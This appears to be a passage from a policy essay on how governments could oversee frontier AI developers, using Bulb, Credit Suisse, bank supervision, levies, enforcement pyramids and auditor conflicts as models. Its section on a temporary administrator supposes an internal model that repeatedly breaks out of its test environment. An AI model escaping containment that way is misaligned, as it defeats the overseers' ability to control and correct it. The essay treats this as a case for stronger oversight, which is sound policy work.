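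Bulb's advisers contacted 77 possible buyers, but only Octopus Energy made a final bid. The government's gross outlay was about £3 billion. Octopus Energy made its last repayment in September 2024 and says the government made a £1.5 billion profit. Accounts from the energy department (DESNZ) show its £2.9 billion Bulb asset falling to zero in the year to March 2025, which is consistent with the repayment but doesn't confirm the profit. The government was also lucky, because it had left itself exposed to wholesale prices, which then fell. As late as November 2022, official forecasters expected a gross cost of £6.5 billion.

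The sale also left fewer companies able to replace the next large supplier that fails, because it raised the six largest suppliers' share of household electricity from about 83 to 88 per cent.

Customers of AI developers can often switch as well. The US Treasury removed Claude within about a week in 2026. An overseer could require hospitals, banks and utilities that rely on one developer to hold a contract with a second and to practise switching. Finding enough capacity would be harder, because if a developer with a third of the market stopped, its rivals would have to meet 50 per cent more demand. The stopped developer would no longer be using its computers, but its contracts might keep them idle. A rule that let cloud companies rent them to rivals at once would make the backup contracts much more useful.

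### Why Switzerland did not use its plan for Credit Suisse

Large banks have to plan for their own failure. *Resolution* means managing a failed bank so that its vital services continue while its shareholders and some of its lenders bear the losses. In the plan for Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator FINMA would have converted the bank's bonds into shares, a step called *bail-in*, and reopened it with new capital. FINMA had given Credit Suisse full marks for its planning months before it needed rescuing, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

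Customers withdrew money so fast in March 2023 that the bank was close to insolvency within days. On 19 March the authorities announced that its rival UBS would take it over. The Swiss National Bank offered up to 250 billion francs in liquidity. The government guaranteed 100 billion of that and agreed to cover up to 9 billion in losses. UBS ended these guarantees in August, and the government made about 200 million francs from them.

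The plan seems to have been workable. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, reports in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that a full bail-in would have raised the bank's main capital ratio to about 44 per cent. Regulators in Britain and the United States had confirmed they were ready to help.

However, Credit Suisse had enough capital by the official measures but too few customers who trusted it, and the Swiss authorities doubted that a bail-in would bring customers back. Nobody had tried a bail-in on a bank of this kind, and lawyers still had cross-border questions to settle. According to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank. The merger was simpler and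 available that weekend.

The plan also depended on more than one authority. Only FINMA could start a resolution, but only the central bank could lend on the scale the plan needed. The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023) calls this a "de facto veto", though it found that the central bank never questioned providing the money. The group also complained that the authorities had still not explained in detail why they rejected the plan.

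The Financial Stability Board concludes that the resolution framework is sound, because it gave the Swiss an alternative that FINMA would have used if the merger had failed. The Board wrote the framework, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is fair, because a government with no fallback would have had to accept almost any terms from UBS. Even so, Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs, which they probably would not have received in a full resolution.

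An untested resolution plan leaves L uncertain, so officials have to decide with the worst outcome in mind. Suppose the plan costs 10 if it works and 100 if it sets off a wider crisis, while a merger costs 20. If officials give the plan a 70 per cent chance of working, its expected cost is 37 and they choose the merger. At 95 per cent, its expected cost falls to 14.5 and they use the plan. Rehearsals and smaller cases can raise that confidence. American authorities closed three regional banks in the same spring without rescuing their shareholders, although they protected all depositors at two of them.

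Switzerland now has a bigger version of the original problem. No large Swiss rival is left to take over UBS if it fails, so Switzerland would have to rely on the plan.

### Money that the payer cannot withhold

A compulsory levy prevents the overseen party from threatening the overseer's budget. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sets the fees that financial firms pay it and can recover unpaid fees as a debt. A bank that dislikes an investigation therefore cannot cut off the investigators' funding by refusing to pay. This protection is especially useful when most of the losses the overseen party could otherwise inflict would fall on the overseer rather than the public.

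Ofwat also gets its money from compulsory fees, which water companies pay under their licences. These fees did not free it from Thames's lenders, whose power came from new investment, not from Ofwat's budget. WADA could not easily copy the arrangement, since it has no practical way to make a government pay.

Fees can also create dependence if the payers help to set them. American drug companies pay user fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell their products. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites an estimate that these fees fund 65 per cent of the agency's work. The FDA puts the share for its whole budget at just under half. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spends them and whether it meets its deadlines. The money has paid for reviewers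 and faster decisions, but the agency has a reason to keep the companies content because it will have to bargain with them again.

A levy of 0.02 per cent on the $740 billion that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026 would raise $148 million for frontier AI oversight, well above the yearly budget of the UK AI Security Institute. But if each company's payment depended on its sales, an overseer that halted a launch would reduce its own income. The law should fix the total and divide it among the developers, so that the overseer receives the same amount whatever it decides.

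### Supervisors with a right to enter

American bank supervisors can demand almost any document from a large bank, attend its internal meetings and question its staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had dedicated teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another regulator, keeps permanent staff in banks' offices. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so the legal right to information seems to matter more than having staff inside the bank.

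In the earlier example, the risk of losing access made a gentle report worth more to the evaluator than a blunt one. If the evaluator has a right to access that the developer cannot end, the blunt report is worth 10 and the gentle one 8. Good access also raises G, because the overseer can prove harms it would otherwise only suspect.

Supervisors can find problems and still not act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems and had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. Supervisors who spend years with one bank may also come to share its outlook. Regulators try to prevent this by moving staff between banks and by examining the same question at several banks at once.

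Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) argues for public supervisors of this kind at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Supervision gives officials a lot of discretion, so Wills would use it only where no other form of regulation can work, but thinks frontier AI is such a case. Teams of 20 at five developers would require 100 specialists, about as many technical staff as the UK institute had in 2025. The teams would also need a statute. METR's access to Anthropic, by contrast, lasts only as long as Anthropic agrees to it.

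### Penalties small enough to use

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described the *enforcement pyramid* in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. It moves up only if the company refuses to cooperate, first to warning letters, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. It moves back down if the company improves. In the bargaining model, the lower steps keep S below W.

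An enforcement pyramid, in which penalties escalate if a company does not comply, still needs a top penalty that the company believes the regulator would use. Suppose a company ignores a mild penalty, and the next step would cut off a service at a cost of 40 to prevent harm worth 10. The company can see that the regulator won't take that step, so it has little reason to obey the mild penalty either. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators could rely on persuasion mainly because companies knew a much harsher penalty was available. When the company is the sole supplier of a service, the threat to cut it off isn't credible unless someone else can provide the service, so the pyramid works best when there is a substitute.

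FINMA lacked some intermediate powers. FINMA (2023) says it took "far-reaching and invasive measures" against Credit Suisse long before the crisis, and it asks for stronger powers, including personal accountability rules for senior managers. Swissinfo's *Who's to blame for the demise of Credit Suisse?* notes that FINMA had repeatedly sought powers to fine banks and name offenders publicly.

Overseers can also use missing powers as an excuse for not acting. Swissinfo cites a Reuters report that FINMA vetoed a central bank plan to nationalise Credit Suisse about six months before the takeover. FINMA has not directly answered the accusation. Wenger (2025) reports in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle?* that a parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed the bank's management but found that the authorities should have been more alert. More options would probably have helped FINMA,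 but it did not use all the ones it had.

California's SB 53 offers little between publicity and a fine of at most $1 million per violation. A fuller set of steps for AI developers could run as follows:

- a published warning
- outside tests at the developer's expense
- a 30-day delay to one model
- a limit on how many copies of an internal model may run at once
- suspension of that model
- a temporary administrator for the company

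If a developer expected a new model to bring in $1 billion a month, a 30-day delay would cost it up to a thousand times the maximum fine, but still far less than leaving the American market.

### Who should pay AI auditors?

Several American proposals would have private auditors do much of the checking. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). The IVOs would audit developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this year.

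Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) argue that private specialists understand AI better than legislators do and can update their standards faster. Freedman and Hadfield point out in Fortune (2026) that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are safe to fly. Boeing is an awkward example, because the US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for IVOs, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms.

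The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies the main weakness in these proposals. The developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one.

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Some factories chose and paid their pollution auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, but it strongly suggests that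 developers should not hire their own auditors.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund for AI that would select and pay the assessors. A levy could supply the money.

The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. In a separate essay, the institute adds that insurers gain when risk falls after they sell a policy, which is why car insurers have paid for research on safer headlights.

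But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Suppose the limit is $10 billion. A $1 trillion catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance has an expected cost of $1 billion to society but only $10 million to the insurer. A $1 billion accident with a 2 per cent chance has an expected cost of $20 million to both. The insurer would care twice as much about the accident, although the catastrophe's expected cost to society is 50 times higher.

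Insurers may also avoid examining their clients too closely. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes how a cyber insurer that finds a flaw in a client's network and does nothing can face a claim itself, so it may prefer not to know. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify clients' security. In January 2026 an industry body introduced new forms for excluding AI from policies, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. A law making insurance compulsory would therefore have to create a market that many insurers are now avoiding.

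Insurers and large customers could also demand audits, even if no law required them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded an institute to promote AI auditing, makes this argument in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The institute's funders include an AI insurance company, which would probably benefit if he were right.

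Public supervisors do not need to win clients, but they have other conflicts of interest. Ministers may want the industry's investment, and officials may want to work there later. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. It also warns that public auditors of AI may have to rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell AI products of their own.

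| | Who chooses the auditor? | Main conflict of interest | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | Strict verifiers lose clients | A public body assigns them and pays from a levy |
| Insurers | The developer, by choosing its insurer | They ignore losses above the policy limit and may avoid finding faults | High compulsory limits and a duty to inspect |
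| Public supervisors | The state | Future jobs in the industry and pressure from ministers | Waiting periods before such jobs, secure terms and published reasons |

The most promising arrangement combines private specialists, assigned by a public supervisor and paid from a levy, with insurance for ordinary accidents. It would still leave the state dependent on a few verifiers. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms could audit most of the largest companies. Three years later, one of them, KPMG, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. American prosecutors, plainly reluctant to bring down another big auditor, let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial. An AI regulator with only two or three competent verifiers would face the same difficulty when one did bad work.

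### A temporary administrator for an AI developer

The strongest sanction in an AI enforcement pyramid could resemble Bulb's administration. For example, a developer with 5,000 employees might have models that answer calls for hospitals and check payments for banks. If its overseer found that a new internal model had repeatedly broken out of its test environment, and management refused to suspend it, a court could appoint an administrator for 90 days, with orders to suspend the new model and keep the older public ones running.

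| What the administrator needs | What could go wrong | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal authority | The company disputes the appointment for months | A statute that sets clear safety grounds and lets the order take effect during an appeal |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Somebody deletes, moves or steals them | An encrypted copy at a second site, which two separate key-holders must open together |
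| Computing contracts | Cloud companies cancel or demand payment at once | A ban on cancelling while the administrator pays, and a public guarantee |
| Credentials | A few engineers control the accounts and signing keys | Emergency accounts that the overseer tests twice a year |
| Staff | Key people resign in the first week | A list of essential staff and retention payments agreed in advance |
| Money | Customers stop paying while the bills continue | A credit line that the government has already approved |

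Keeping the old models running may be feasible. A trained model is a finished file that customers can keep using for a while even if nobody improves it. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 employees can run the service, watch for misuse and repair security flaws. If they earn an average of $600,000 a year, doubling their pay for 90 days costs about $45 million. If computing costs $1 billion a month and customers pay $800 million, the administrator also has to cover a $600 million shortfall over those 90 days. These sums are large, but smaller than what Britain advanced for Bulb.

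The arrangement would not last long. Attackers would find new weaknesses in the models, and customers would leave for better ones, so the administrator would need to return the company to acceptable managers or sell it. The most likely buyers would be rival developers, and selling to them would make the industry more concentrated, as the sales of Bulb and Credit Suisse did in theirs. Computers in other countries would also be a problem unless the governments there had agreed to cooperate.

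Frontier research is different because it depends on what a few hundred people know and want to work on, and no court can make them stay. California employers largely cannot stop staff from joining a competitor, and rivals quickly offered jobs to OpenAI's staff during the company's 2023 board crisis. Retention pay might keep some researchers, but those who could earn as much elsewhere would also need to believe in what the administrator was doing.

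However, the overseer may still achieve its purpose if the research is lost. Suppose G is 10 and L is 40, of which 34 comes from interrupting the service and 6 from losing the research team. If the administrator can keep the service running with a loss of 2 instead of 34, L falls to 8, below G, and the overseer can act even if every researcher leaves. But this works only if the researchers can't rebuild the dangerous model at a rival. If they can, the overseer loses 8 and prevents little harm, so the same safety limits have to apply to all the main developers.

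A power like this would also be easy to abuse. An administrator answerable to a minister could remove restrictions like the two that Anthropic refused to drop for the US defence department. The statute should therefore leave the appointment to a judge and bar the administrator from training new models or relaxing existing safeguards. Its safety grounds should be easier to prove than the vague performance test that has made special administration a weak threat against Thames Water.

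### Would the overseer lose touch with the industry?

An overseer with its own funding and secure powers could lose the expertise it gets from industry and become accountable to nobody. The concern about expertise is reasonable because most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The AI Now Institute accepts that agencies that try to stop staff from moving to and from industry may be unable to hire top specialists, especially in fields that change quickly.

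But these arrangements don't require the overseer to avoid the industry. Supervisors in a bank talk to its staff all the time, and the bank cannot end the conversation when it dislikes a question. An AI overseer could hire from developers and let its staff return to them after a paid break. If 30 specialists left each year and the overseer paid each $250,000 to wait a year before joining a developer, it would spend $7.5 million a year, about 5 per cent of the $148 million levy. Some people would still refuse to join on those terms, which would leave the overseer somewhat less expert.

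By law, Switzerland's central bank cannot take instructions and does not have to justify refusing to lend during a resolution. The Expert Group concluded that the central bank could not in practice be held accountable for such decisions, even though those decisions could determine whether FINMA's plan worked.

An overseer can answer to courts and legislators without depending on the companies it checks. Companies could appeal against sanctions in court, and legislators could question officials and order audits. Legislators could also change the levy, but only at fixed intervals, so that it would be harder to punish the overseer for a single unpopular decision. The overseer should have to publish the reasons for its decisions, after a short delay if they contain sensitive information. This should include decisions not to act, which usually attract less scrutiny than fines.
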